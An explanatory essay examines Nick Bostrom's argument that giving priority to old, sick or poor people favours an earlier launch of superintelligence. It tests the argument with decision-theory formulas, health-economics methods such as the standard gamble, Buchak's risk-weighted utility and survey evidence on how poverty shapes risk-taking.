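# Risk acceptance by disadvantaged people and the timing of risky transformative technologies

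## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some technologies could greatly lengthen and improve human life but might also kill everyone, and how soon a society should introduce them is an open question in ethics. People who are old, ill or poor may have less to lose if such a technology fails and more to gain if it works, so an early date may suit them better than it suits people who are young, healthy and comfortable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applied this idea to superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, and concluded that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier arrival.

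### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom's central comparison is with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. The daily risk of a fatal heart attack is small, but it grows and accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how much they value distant years against near ones, and how much better they would feel once cured. Timing also matters, because a more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may not live that long.

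Bostrom offers the heart patient in place of an earlier comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player spins the cylinder of a revolver holding one round and fires at his own head. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the roulette comparison in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argued that nobody can control an AI that improves itself, and that even a safer version of such a system would amount to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They recommended a pause and saw no need to hurry. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, had complained that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being.

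The two comparisons differ in what happens to someone who declines. A roulette player who puts the gun down is in no more danger than before the game, while a heart patient who turns down surgery still has heart disease. The same probability of death can therefore be foolish to accept in roulette and sensible to accept in surgery. Bostrom's dispute with Hunt and Yampolskiy is largely about whether there is any hurry. In his version, Russell also objects to who holds the gun. The surgery comparison does not answer that objection, because a patient consents only to their own operation.

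### Why refusing is not safe either

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom. Estimates based on United Nations data are similar. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day, and IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses projections from the same UN data, gives 172,975 a day. Demographers expect yearly deaths to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages (Ritchie and Mathieu, *How many people die and how many are born each year*, 2023). These figures count all deaths, not only those a new technology could prevent.

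Bostrom adds dangers to civilisation as a whole, which he expects to increase as other powerful technologies appear. He sees the choice as one between two risky paths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Both outcomes end in death for each person now alive, though at very different times. They differ greatly for humanity, because without AI people die over many decades and their children carry on, whereas if AI kills everyone, nobody is left.

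### Terms

The argument borrows some of its vocabulary from medicine and some from moral philosophy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Having a lower level of well-being, through illness, poverty or a short life (philosophers dispute which measure applies) | A person with terminal cancer, compared with a healthy person of the same age and income |
| Launch | The moment at which someone puts a transformative technology into effect for everyone | A company releases a superintelligence to act throughout the economy |
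| Background mortality | The yearly chance of dying if no launch takes place | 1 in 40 in Bostrom's basic model |
| Life expectancy | The average number of years that people in a given situation have left | About 40 years for the present world population, on Bostrom's estimate |
| QALY (quality-adjusted life year) | A year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is | Ten years at a weight of 0.5 make five QALYs |
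| Separable risk | A risk that one person can take without exposing others | Bypass surgery |
| Shared risk | A risk that falls on everyone at once if anyone takes it | Launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone |
| Person-affecting view | The view that a choice should answer to its effects on people who exist now | Extinction is bad because of what the people now alive would lose |
| Impersonal view | The view that people who might exist later count as well | Extinction is also bad because no later generations would live |
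| Prioritarianism | The view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it | An extra year of health counts for more if it goes to the sicker of two patients |

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, which he acknowledges in a footnote is a simplification. Superintelligence may instead arrive through a long series of advances and deployments that gradually spread through the economy. He uses a single event because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to carry over to messier cases. His basic model also allows only two outcomes: either the launch succeeds and everyone's prospects improve, or it fails and everyone dies.

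If a person's yearly chance of dying, or background mortality, never changes, their remaining life expectancy is one divided by that chance. Bostrom starts from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 years and a median age of a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40 years. This gives a background mortality of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. For life after a successful launch, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk at the level of healthy young adults in rich countries, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He compares the 40 years with the 1,400 to get his acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of death at which taking the gamble is still at least as good for a person as refusing it.

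If eight billion people died at the annual rate of 2.5%, there would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Real mortality is low in youth and rises steeply with age, which a constant rate does not reflect. National death rates can also mislead. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) defines the crude death rate as deaths in a year per 1,000 people, with no adjustment for age, so a country with many old people reports a higher rate than a younger country even when the two have similar mortality at each age. Averages like these leave out the differences that matter most to an argument about the old and the sick.

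Bostrom uses QALYs to count improvements in the quality of life as well as added years. He gives life after launch a higher weight than life before it, and in one version of the model the weight is twice as high. If a person's present life is painful or very poor, its weight is low, so each year they might lose in the gamble is a smaller loss.

The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views can change the answer completely. Bostrom argued from the impersonal side in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The person-affecting case for speed also predates the 2026 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that people alive now are at risk of dying within the century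 and that advanced technology might save them. The 2026 paper develops this argument in a series of models and also examines how the best date differs between groups of people.

### The argument in six premises

Bostrom discusses the worse off in one part of a longer paper and leaves out some of the steps needed to get from his reasoning there to a decision. The list below reconstructs the argument with those steps added.

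1. Worse-off people can rationally accept a higher risk of death for a large gain.
2. Waiting costs them more than it costs other people.
3. The gains from a successful launch would reach them.
4. Justice gives their interests extra weight.
5. A society may settle a shared risk by weighing interests, without everyone's agreement.
6. The people who count are those who exist now.

**Conclusion:** launch should come earlier than an unweighted calculation says.

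The first premise is about what would serve people's interests, which they may judge differently themselves. Bostrom notes that an old person who loves a grandchild may want a slower pace than their own prospects would justify, and that groups may disagree about how dangerous the technology is or how good life after it would be. The second premise is about time. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may not live to take the gamble later, when the odds could be better.

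These two premises do not always pick out the same people. A poor 20-year-old has a reason to accept more risk but may have decades to wait, while a rich 85-year-old has a comfortable life but very little time left. Bostrom says that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable all have reason to want an earlier date than people who are secure and satisfied. He argues that people who are poor today can still expect, on average, to die sooner, because the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries but do not close it.

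The fourth premise, prioritarianism, is easy to confuse with the first. Bostrom uses the example of a hundred-dollar bill to distinguish them. A poor person will usually benefit more from the money than a rich one. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that the bill would benefit both equally. A prioritarian would still prefer to give it to the poor person, who is worse off overall. In the case of superintelligence, this means that the interests of the sick and the poor count for more, even after accounting for how much they stand to gain.

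The paper gives less attention to the other three premises. In Bostrom's models, everyone benefits from success. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, but places these questions outside his scope. The fifth premise is needed because he asks which date would be best, and knowing that does not show that anyone may impose the date on people who object. The surgery case avoids this problem because the risk is separable. The sixth premise is a perspective he adopts for the analysis, and he does not defend it in the paper against the impersonal view.

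The conclusion is a comparison between two dates, so "earlier" need not mean "now". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two groups of equal size. The best launch date is two years away for the first group, whose members are ill, and ten years away for the second, whose members are healthy. Each group's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best date. If both groups count equally, the best compromise is to launch in six years. If the ill count double, it is to launch in (2 × 2 + 10)/3 years, or four years and eight months, which is sixteen months earlier.

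### The stated scope of Bostrom's paper

Bostrom considers only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations, the ordinary secular kind that most educated people would recognise. He sets aside subjects such as theology, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds, although he thinks them relevant and important. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on the forum LessWrong opens with a note that judging which timeline is best all things considered requires taking other important factors into account. That version is also a little more cautious in places. For example, it describes as "plausible" the claim that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, which the working paper describes as "clear".

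Another limit on applying the models is that they treat timing as something someone could freely choose. In reality nobody has full control, and any attempt to speed up or slow down AI would have effects besides changing the date. A pause might, for example, push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. For such reasons, Bostrom writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

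He does sum up the practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It means moving quickly until artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work) is within reach, then being ready to slow down before full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system. The phrase also appears in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in February 2026 in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

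Some readers have nevertheless taken the paper as advocacy. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, described it in an online essay as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This reading has some basis, since the first half of Bostrom's slogan recommends speed. But these readers give less weight to the second half and to his statement that the models alone do not support any policy.

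## How much risk of death a badly-off person can rationally accept

The argument begins with the claim that worse-off people can rationally accept a higher risk of death for a large gain. The simplest case to examine is a now-or-never choice between launching the technology today, with some probability that everyone dies at once, and never launching it. Real decisions usually include the option of waiting for better odds, but leaving that option out makes it easier to see how much depends on a person's present circumstances.

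### The now-or-never threshold

"Rational" here means following expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Some other theories of rational choice permit extra caution about the worst outcome.

Suppose a person has a yearly chance m₀ of dying if there is no launch, and a lower yearly chance m₁ after a successful one. If these chances never change, the person can expect 1/m₀ more years without the technology and 1/m₁ with it. Each year has a quality weight of q₀ before launch and q₁ afterwards. Refusing the gamble is then worth q₀/m₀ QALYs. Taking it is worth q₁/m₁ QALYs if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a probability x of death, the gamble is at least as good as refusing when

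(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ ≥ q₀/m₀

Rearranging this gives the acceptable-risk threshold:

x = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The highest risk of death a person can rationally accept depends on how much their present prospects are worth compared with the life they would have if the gamble succeeded. If their present prospects are worth a tenth as much, they can accept a risk of up to 90%.

Ignoring quality of life, Bostrom's 40 years are a little under 3% of his 1,400, so the threshold is about 97%. He bases the 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy young adults. He considers the figure conservative because most of those deaths have external causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of them too.

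The 97% figure is only the break-even point against never launching. At that risk, launching gives an average of about 40 years of life, the same as refusing, but with a 3% chance of an extremely long life and a 97% chance of immediate death. Launching at half the risk would be far better, and launching a few years later at a tenth of the risk might be too. The figure does not show that a 97% risk is a good one to take, or that people would agree to it. In the LessWrong version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

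The calculation also leaves out some of what people care about. Häggström objects that most of Bostrom's analysis deals with hedonic well-being (how good people's lives feel to them) and neglects their preferences. A dying composer, for example, might care more about whether anyone will be left to play her music than about her own last months, so she would have a great deal to lose even though she has few QALYs left.

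Bostrom adds in a footnote that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% about 1,400 years each. Anyone who did not know which group they would be in would face the same personal odds as in the original gamble. Many people would still find such a launch monstrous. A risk threshold based on one person's prospects therefore cannot determine what a society may do.

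### Where disadvantage makes a difference

Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, in which success raises life expectancy from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing remains untreated. The table applies the formula to three invented people who would all have the same life expectancy, at full quality, after a success.

| Prospects without a launch | Threshold if success gives 60 years | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years |
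|---|---|---|
| 40 years at full quality | 33% | 97.1% |
| 40 years at half quality | 67% | 98.6% |
| 10 years at full quality | 83% | 99.3% |

The thresholds of the best-off and worst-off people in the table are 50 percentage points apart with the 60-year prize, but only about two points apart with the 1,400-year prize. If everyone agreed that the risk was 50%, the best-off person should refuse it for the smaller prize, while the other two should accept. For the larger prize, all three should accept any risk below 97%.

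Disadvantage therefore matters most when the possible gain is modest. When the gain is enormous, even a healthy person's remaining 40 years are small by comparison, and having only ten left barely changes how much risk it is rational to accept. This limits how much the first premise matters in Bostrom's main scenario. If a launch offered 1,400 good years and the only alternative were never to launch, comfortable people would have almost as strong a reason to take the risk as dying people.

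If people care less about the distant future, a very long life is worth less to them, and differences in their current prospects matter again. Bostrom's medium discount rate reduces the value of future life by 3% a year, in addition to the chance of not being alive to enjoy it, so the expected value of a life becomes q/(m + 0.03). At this rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 discounted years and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The threshold for a person with 40 good years left drops from 97% to 44%. It is 72% for someone with the same 40 years at half quality and 76% for someone with ten years left.

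### Diminishing value of extra years

The basic formula treats every year as equally valuable, however many a person already has. Bostrom doubts that most people see their lives this way. He observes that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, even if heads also came with a bonus of $10,000 or one more year. Under the basic formula, a person should be indifferent to the coin flip without a bonus and accept it with any bonus.

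To allow for this, Bostrom uses a power utility function. If a life contains x QALYs, its value is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures curvature, or how quickly additional years lose value. A curvature of zero brings back the basic formula. For curvatures between zero and one, the threshold becomes

1 − [(q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)]^(1−γ)

Bostrom's medium value for γ is 0.26. With a 60-year prize, this lowers the thresholds in the table from 33% to 26%, from 67% to 56% and from 83% to 73%. With a 1,400-year prize, they fall to 93%, 96% and 97%. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin flip unless heads multiplied their remaining life by about 2.55, from 40 years to 102.

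The curvature of 0.26 comes from health economics, where estimates typically imply values between 0.15 and 0.35. As curvature rises across that range, the threshold for a healthy person with 40 years left and a 60-year prize falls from 29% to 23%. Bostrom also tries an exponential function, under which the acceptable risk can be considerably lower when the prize is very large.

Applying these estimates to a launch is a large extrapolation, because nobody has ever made a real choice with 1,400 years at stake. *Measuring Aversion to Health Risks* criticises the usual coefficient of relative risk aversion as a local measure, suitable only for trivial risks, whereas medical decisions often concern life and death. A power function assumes that the coefficient is the same at every scale.

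Much stronger curvature would lower the threshold. At 0.9, the threshold for a 1,400-year prize is 30% for the person with 40 good years left and 39% for the person with ten. At a curvature of one or more, the function gives a life of zero further years a value of minus infinity, so no prize could justify any risk of immediate death. People don't follow such a rule, since they accept some risk of death even when they drive to work.

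Anyone who uses strong curvature must therefore choose a finite value for death, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose the curvature is one, so that the value of life grows with the logarithm of the years remaining, and success gives 60 years. If immediate death is as bad as having only one more year, the person with 40 years left can accept a risk of up to 10%, and the person with ten can accept up to 44%. If death is as bad as having only one more day, the limits fall to 4% and 18%. At a curvature of two, with death again as bad as having one more year, even an endless life could not justify a risk above 2.5% for the first person or 10% for the second.

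Economists have the same difficulty when they weigh life against money. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, showed that greater aversion to financial risk can raise or lower what someone would pay for safety. The direction depends partly on how surviving with no money compares with death, and they note that assumptions about this would be difficult to test.

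The worse-off person has the higher threshold in all of these calculations. This must be so whenever two people face the same prize and place the same value on death, because the one with poorer prospects gives up less by gambling. Expected utility theory thus supports the first premise as a claim about who can rationally accept more risk, but the percentages depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can verify. The ranking can fail if death would be worse for one person than for the other, for instance because one has young children.

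### The standard gamble

Health economists run this kind of calculation in reverse, using the risk of death a person would accept to measure how bad an illness is. In a standard gamble, a researcher asks someone to choose between living with a condition and taking a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills immediately. The researcher varies the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns patients with a type of brain tumour, sets the condition's quality weight equal to the chance of perfect health at that point. Someone who would accept up to a 20% risk of death to escape a condition therefore gives life with it a weight of 0.8.

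YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) explains the usual version, in which a person would live for the same number of years with the condition as after the cure, so only quality of life differs. In the threshold formula, m₀ equals m₁ and q₁ equals one, so the threshold is 1 − q₀. The threshold is higher if the gamble also offers extra years. For a person with a quality weight of 0.8 and 40 years left, the formula gives a threshold of 20% for a cure alone, 33% for an extension to 60 years at the same quality, and 47% for both together.

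Interviewers usually approach the point of indifference in steps. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* gives an example in which the worst outcome is a poor breast reconstruction rather than death. The interviewer offers the patient a choice between a guaranteed good reconstruction and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient takes the gamble, the interviewer changes the odds to 90% and 10%, and keeps worsening them until the patient prefers the guaranteed result.

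*Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* asked patients to choose the highest risk they would accept from a menu that called death "failure". Patients could also say that they would take a treatment with no chance of success. The paper took this answer as a sign that the patient considered the condition worse than being dead. Such a condition has a negative quality weight, so the threshold formula gives a figure above 100%. Bostrom excludes this case by assuming that all quality weights are positive, although some of the most miserable people may fall into it.

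In *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices*, Wakker and Stiggelbout point to abundant evidence that people do not follow expected utility theory when they choose between risks. They argue that the standard gamble therefore overestimates both people's aversion to risk and the quality of life in poor health. If they are right, thresholds that use standard-gamble weights are too low for sick people, which matters for the first premise. Using these weights can also make the reasoning circular. If a researcher takes a weight from a patient's answer to a gamble and then uses it to calculate what risk the patient should accept for a cure, the result will be the same answer the patient gave.

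### The dead-anyway effect

A well-known result in economics seems at first to contradict the idea that people close to death should take more risks. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argued that someone likely to die soon may rationally pay more than a healthy person for the same reduction in risk. They named this the dead-anyway effect. Most people get more use from money while alive than after death, so someone who will probably die anyway loses little by spending it. A person with a fatal disease might rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

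Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the point with a six-chamber revolver. Removing one bullet lowers the risk of death by one-sixth, whether the gun holds four bullets or one. A rational player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, because with three bullets left there is still a one-half chance of dying, in which case the money would be worth less. People tend to feel the opposite. As an invented example, suppose that money is worthless to the dead and that a survivor's well-being is proportional to wealth. A player should then pay up to a third of their wealth to remove one of four bullets, but only up to a sixth to remove a single bullet.

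Eeckhoudt and Hammitt give the general formula. If p is the chance of dying in the current period, the rate at which a person will exchange money for a very small reduction in risk is

[u(alive) − u(dead)] / [(1 − p) × u′(alive) + p × u′(dead)]

The numerator is the difference in value between living and dying at the person's present wealth. The denominator is the expected value of one more dollar, where u′ is the value that dollar adds in each state. As p rises, the denominator gives more weight to death, where money is less useful, so it shrinks and the person will pay more for the same reduction in risk. If money is worthless after death, someone facing a 50% chance of dying will pay twice as much for a tiny reduction in risk as someone facing almost none.

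The dead-anyway effect is compatible with a high acceptable-risk threshold because in both cases people stake something that is worth little to them. In the threshold calculation, a dying person stakes their few remaining years for a chance of many more. In the dead-anyway effect, they stake money that they will probably not live to spend. Consider a patient with ten years left and an operation that would give 60 years but has a 50% death rate. The operation gives 30 years on average, so by the basic formula the patient should accept it. Under the same assumptions about money as in the revolver example, the patient should also pay up to a sixth of their wealth for a surgeon who could reduce the death rate to 40%.

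Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, showed that the effect can reverse when people want to leave money to their families and much of their wealth consists of future earnings. Death would end those earnings, so the family might need each remaining dollar more than the person would have needed it alive. A poor parent with no life insurance could easily be in this position. Breyer and Felder found the evidence inconclusive and mentioned a questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which people mostly offered more when the starting risk was lower.

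People may also pay less to remove one danger when they face others. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a large background risk of death can substantially lower willingness to pay, while small background risks make almost no difference. Escaping one disease is worth less to someone who will probably die of another. A successful launch of the kind Bostrom imagines would largely avoid this problem by treating most diseases together.

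Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think governments should spend as freely as a dying person would. A patient's poor prospects do not make public money less valuable to the other people who provide it, so they recommend correcting for the dead-anyway effect when society pays. Similar caution applies to a launch, because a dying person who votes for one risks other people's lives as well as their own, and those lives may be long and good.

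### Having less to lose and valuing life less

A high threshold can reflect a strong desire for the years that success would bring. It does not imply that the person cares little about living, because the formula compares two lives that the same person might have. If someone came to value every year ten times as much, both before and after a launch, their threshold would not change.

Old people in poor health often value their lives highly. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies a quality weight of at least 11/12. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance to give up time, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. Someone with such a high weight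 and two years left could still rationally accept a risk of death of about 97% for a chance at 60 good years, because they have few years to lose, not because they place a low value on each year.

Willingness to pay can be equally misleading about poor people, who may offer little for safety because they need the money for food and rent. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a related high-payment effect, in which each purchase of safety leaves a person poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up. They suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent one-tenth of an expected death, while a typical individual who faced that one-in-ten risk of death alone would hardly pay that much.

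Comparing the lives of different people is harder, and the first premise then has an uncomfortable consequence. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that wealth makes life better, and conclude that citizens who did not yet know their own future wealth would agree to put a higher value on reducing risks to wealthier lives. Bostrom's claim that the poor have less to lose rests on a similar assumption, since it gives their present lives a lower quality weight. If a society simply added up QALYs, that lower weight would make the gamble more attractive on poor people's behalf, but it would also make it less important to keep them alive without a launch. Prioritarianism can offset this, but it needs a separate justification, because the threshold formula does not supply one.

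## Whether illness and poverty make people bolder or more cautious

The calculations so far imply that people with worse prospects can rationally accept a higher risk of death. Yet poor people often turn down gambles with money or crops that would leave them better off on average, and some social scientists think they are right to do so. Others argue that poverty gives people good reason to gamble. Both sides assume that there is a critical level of resources below which life becomes much worse.

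### Safety first and the desperation threshold

The political scientist James Scott described caution among peasants in Southeast Asia. A family that grows barely enough to eat would go hungry if a harvest failed, so it will prefer a crop with a low but dependable yield to one that yields more on average but sometimes fails. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) quotes Scott's account of a "danger zone" in which a household's food supply, security and status decline steeply. Under safety-first reasoning, staying out of that zone comes before any possible gain.

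De Courson and Nettle use a similar critical level, which they call the desperation threshold, to explain why some poor people take great risks. Agents in their model repeatedly choose between working alone, cooperating and exploiting others. Exploitation represents crimes such as theft. Working alone leaves an agent's resources unchanged. In the default version, an agent who exploits others gains five units two times in three and otherwise loses ten as punishment, so the average gain is zero. Any agent who ends a round below the critical level also receives a fixed penalty.

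For an agent slightly below the critical level, exploitation can be the only way to get above it in one round, so it is the best choice despite its poor average return. An agent slightly above the level should often work alone, even when others are trustworthy, because one bad outcome could drop them below it. Doubling the punishment to 20 units barely changes what desperate agents should do, since they would be below the critical level anyway.

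Safety-first caution and desperate boldness are therefore compatible. A person should refuse even quite favourable odds if the safe option keeps them above the critical level and losing the gamble would drop them below it. They should accept even quite poor odds if the safe option leaves them below that level, a win would lift them above it, and falling further would do them little harm.

The same condition applies to choices about money. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) describes a choice between a guaranteed €400 and a 50% chance of €800. Someone who is €300 short of meeting basic needs should take the €400, which covers the shortfall. Someone who is €600 short should gamble, because only the €800 would cover theirs.

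The case for expecting boldness is weaker for people whose poverty or illness is likely to be temporary, because someone who will probably recover anyway has less reason to gamble. When De Courson and Nettle let agents' fortunes change a lot for reasons unrelated to their choices, agents had to be much poorer before exploitation became worthwhile.

### Applying the condition to a risk of death

Models of this kind come from research on how animals search for food. The classic example is a small bird in winter that must find enough calories to survive the night. If a safe patch of ground has too little food to keep the bird alive, it loses nothing by trying a riskier one. Bostrom's heart patient is in nearly the same position, because only surgery could save the patient's life.

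Poverty is usually different. Someone below the critical level who loses a bet is still poor, but if they gamble with their life and lose, they also lose all the years they would have had. The desperation account supports taking a high risk of death only if the person considers life below the critical level little better than death.

Suppose two poor people each have 40 years left, and a successful launch would give them 40 years at full quality. One rates her present life at 0.7 of full quality, so by the threshold formula she can accept a risk of death of up to 30%. The other rates his at 0.1 and can accept up to 90%. Only the second is desperate in the sense the argument requires, though they might have the same income.

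Safety-first reasoning also applies to losses short of death, which Bostrom's two-outcome model leaves out. A launch could destroy many people's livelihoods without killing anyone. Families without savings would have the most to fear from that, for the same reason they do from a failed harvest.

### Buchak's account of risk attitudes

How much risk it is rational to take may depend on more than a person's circumstances. In *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that two people with the same beliefs and values can rationally choose differently when offered the same gamble, because one may give extra weight to the worse outcomes and the other to the better ones.

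Buchak describes two people who might prefer a guaranteed $50 to a coin flip for $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket home, so a second $50 is worth less to them than the first. The other values every dollar equally but dislikes taking chances. Standard expected utility theory explains both preferences by the diminishing value of additional money. Buchak thinks this explanation is right for the first person but wrong for the second.

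In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, each person has a risk function, r, as well as probabilities and utilities. It gives the weight that a person places on the best outcomes when their combined probability is p. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

(value of the worse outcome) + r(p) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse)

If r(p) equals p, the theory is the same as ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might give a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.4, while a risk-inclined person might give it 0.6. r must never fall as p rises, because nobody should prefer a smaller chance of a good result. Buchak also allows that extreme attitudes to risk may be unreasonable.

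If the launch is now or never and death is valued at zero, the rule is to accept when r(1 − x) times the value of success is at least the value of refusing. The table gives the limits for two invented people who would each have 60 good years after a success. For simplicity, it treats every life expectancy as a fixed number of years.

| Prospects without a launch | Risk-avoidant, r(p) = p² | Expected utility, r(p) = p | Risk-inclined, r(p) = √p |
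|---|---|---|---|
| 40 good years | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 10 good years | 59% | 83% | 97% |

When both people have the same attitude to risk, the one with ten years left can always accept more. But a risk-avoidant person with ten years left has almost the same limit as a risk-inclined person with 40. If the person with ten years left were even more cautious, with r(p) = p³, their limit would drop to 45%, below the other person's 56%. Bostrom's claim that worse-off people can accept more risk therefore holds only if other things are equal. If illness or poverty also made people more risk-avoidant, that caution would lower the risk they could accept, while their worse circumstances would raise it.

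Buchak developed the argument for early trials of HIV cures, some of which appear to offer participants more risk than benefit. Under a common standard, a trial is acceptable if a hypothetical reasonable person would find the balance of risk and benefit favourable. Buchak replies that reasonable people do not all require the same balance, so ethics committees should ask whether some reasonable people would take part. She adds that researchers should then screen out volunteers for whom the trial is too risky by their own standards, and check that a volunteer's enthusiasm does not come from overestimating the chance of a cure or from how someone described the trial.

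One objection is that such a policy would place the burden of dangerous research on certain groups. Buchak answers that the volunteers would also get a chance to benefit, and that their boldness need not result from injustice. She contrasts them with someone so poor that taking out a very expensive loan to feed their family becomes rational. In a just world nobody would be in that position, though some people would still be bold by temperament.

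This answer gives only limited support to the argument for an early launch. A poor person who favours one because their present life is bad is more like the borrower than the bold volunteer. Their choice may still be rational, but it is also a sign that someone should have relieved their poverty in another way.

### The case for expected utility

Defenders of expected utility theory object that risk-weighted preferences can lead a person to make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose a patient will have 10 good years without an operation. With it, she has an 80% chance of 15 good years and a 20% chance of immediate death. The operation gives her 12 years on average, so under expected utility theory she should have it. If she is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p², she values the operation at 0.64 × 15, or 9.6 years, and refuses.

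Now suppose she must plan ahead, knowing that a new drug has an even chance of giving her the 15 years without the operation. Planning to have the operation if the drug fails gives her a 90% chance of 15 years overall, which she values at 0.81 × 15, or 12.15. Planning to refuse it gives her an even chance of 15 years or ten, which she values at 10 + 0.25 × 5, or 11.25. She will therefore plan to have the operation, but refuse it if the drug fails.

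Nothing she has learned about the operation explains the change. Expected utility theorists appeal to the sure-thing principle, which holds that outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Both plans give her 15 years if the drug works, so that possibility should not affect her choice. A defender of Buchak can answer that the chance that the drug works changes the overall risk. The patient's plan carries a 10% chance of death when she makes it, but the operation carries a 20% chance once the drug has failed, and a cautious person may care about the difference.

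People with such preferences could support a plan for a future launch, then oppose the launch when the time came, even if they had learned nothing new about the launch itself. An expected utility maximiser would change their mind only if new information changed the odds or the stakes.

Expected utility theorists can also account for some caution by including anxiety or regret in the value of an outcome. Buchak agrees that utilities should include everything a person cares about, but says that many people have preferences that seem reasonable and still don't fit the theory.

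Another defence of expected utility appeals to the long run. Buchak accepts that repeatedly playing a losing lottery is irrational for almost everyone, because the results settle close to the average over many plays. The objection is harder for her to answer when a researcher treats many patients. If they all choose a bold treatment with a lower expected value, and their results are independent, the group will almost certainly do worse on average. Buchak replies that no patient lives the average life, and each may reasonably prefer the chance of an excellent result. The long-run argument has less force for a launch that would save or kill everyone together, because the results would not average out, but it is still an open question whose attitude to risk should decide for everyone.

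### Poor people's choices about money

De Courson and colleagues tested the desperation account in monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. Participants made hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed amount that rose in steps from €100 to €700. On average, they chose the gamble in 2.3 of the seven cases, so most were cautious.

People who found it easier to manage financially took more risks on average. But when the researchers counted people at the two extremes, they found a split among the poorest.

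| Group | Always refused the gamble | Chose the gamble more than four times |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by how secure people felt | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Anyone who chose the gamble more than four times must have turned down a guaranteed amount larger than €400, the gamble's average value. People who did this were twice as common among those who felt least secure as in the whole sample. But even in that group, about twice as many people refused the gamble every time as chose it more than four times.

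The evidence for a turning point is weaker. The prediction was that risk-taking would fall as resources fell, then rise again among the very poorest. This V-shape appeared when resources were measured by people's own sense of security and the model was two connected straight lines, but only 3.9% of responses fell below the turning point. Curved models did not clearly confirm the V-shape, and it did not appear reliably when resources were measured as income relative to costs. People's own assessments may reflect savings and future expenses that the income measure missed. But panic might make someone both feel less secure and take more risks, without poverty being the cause.

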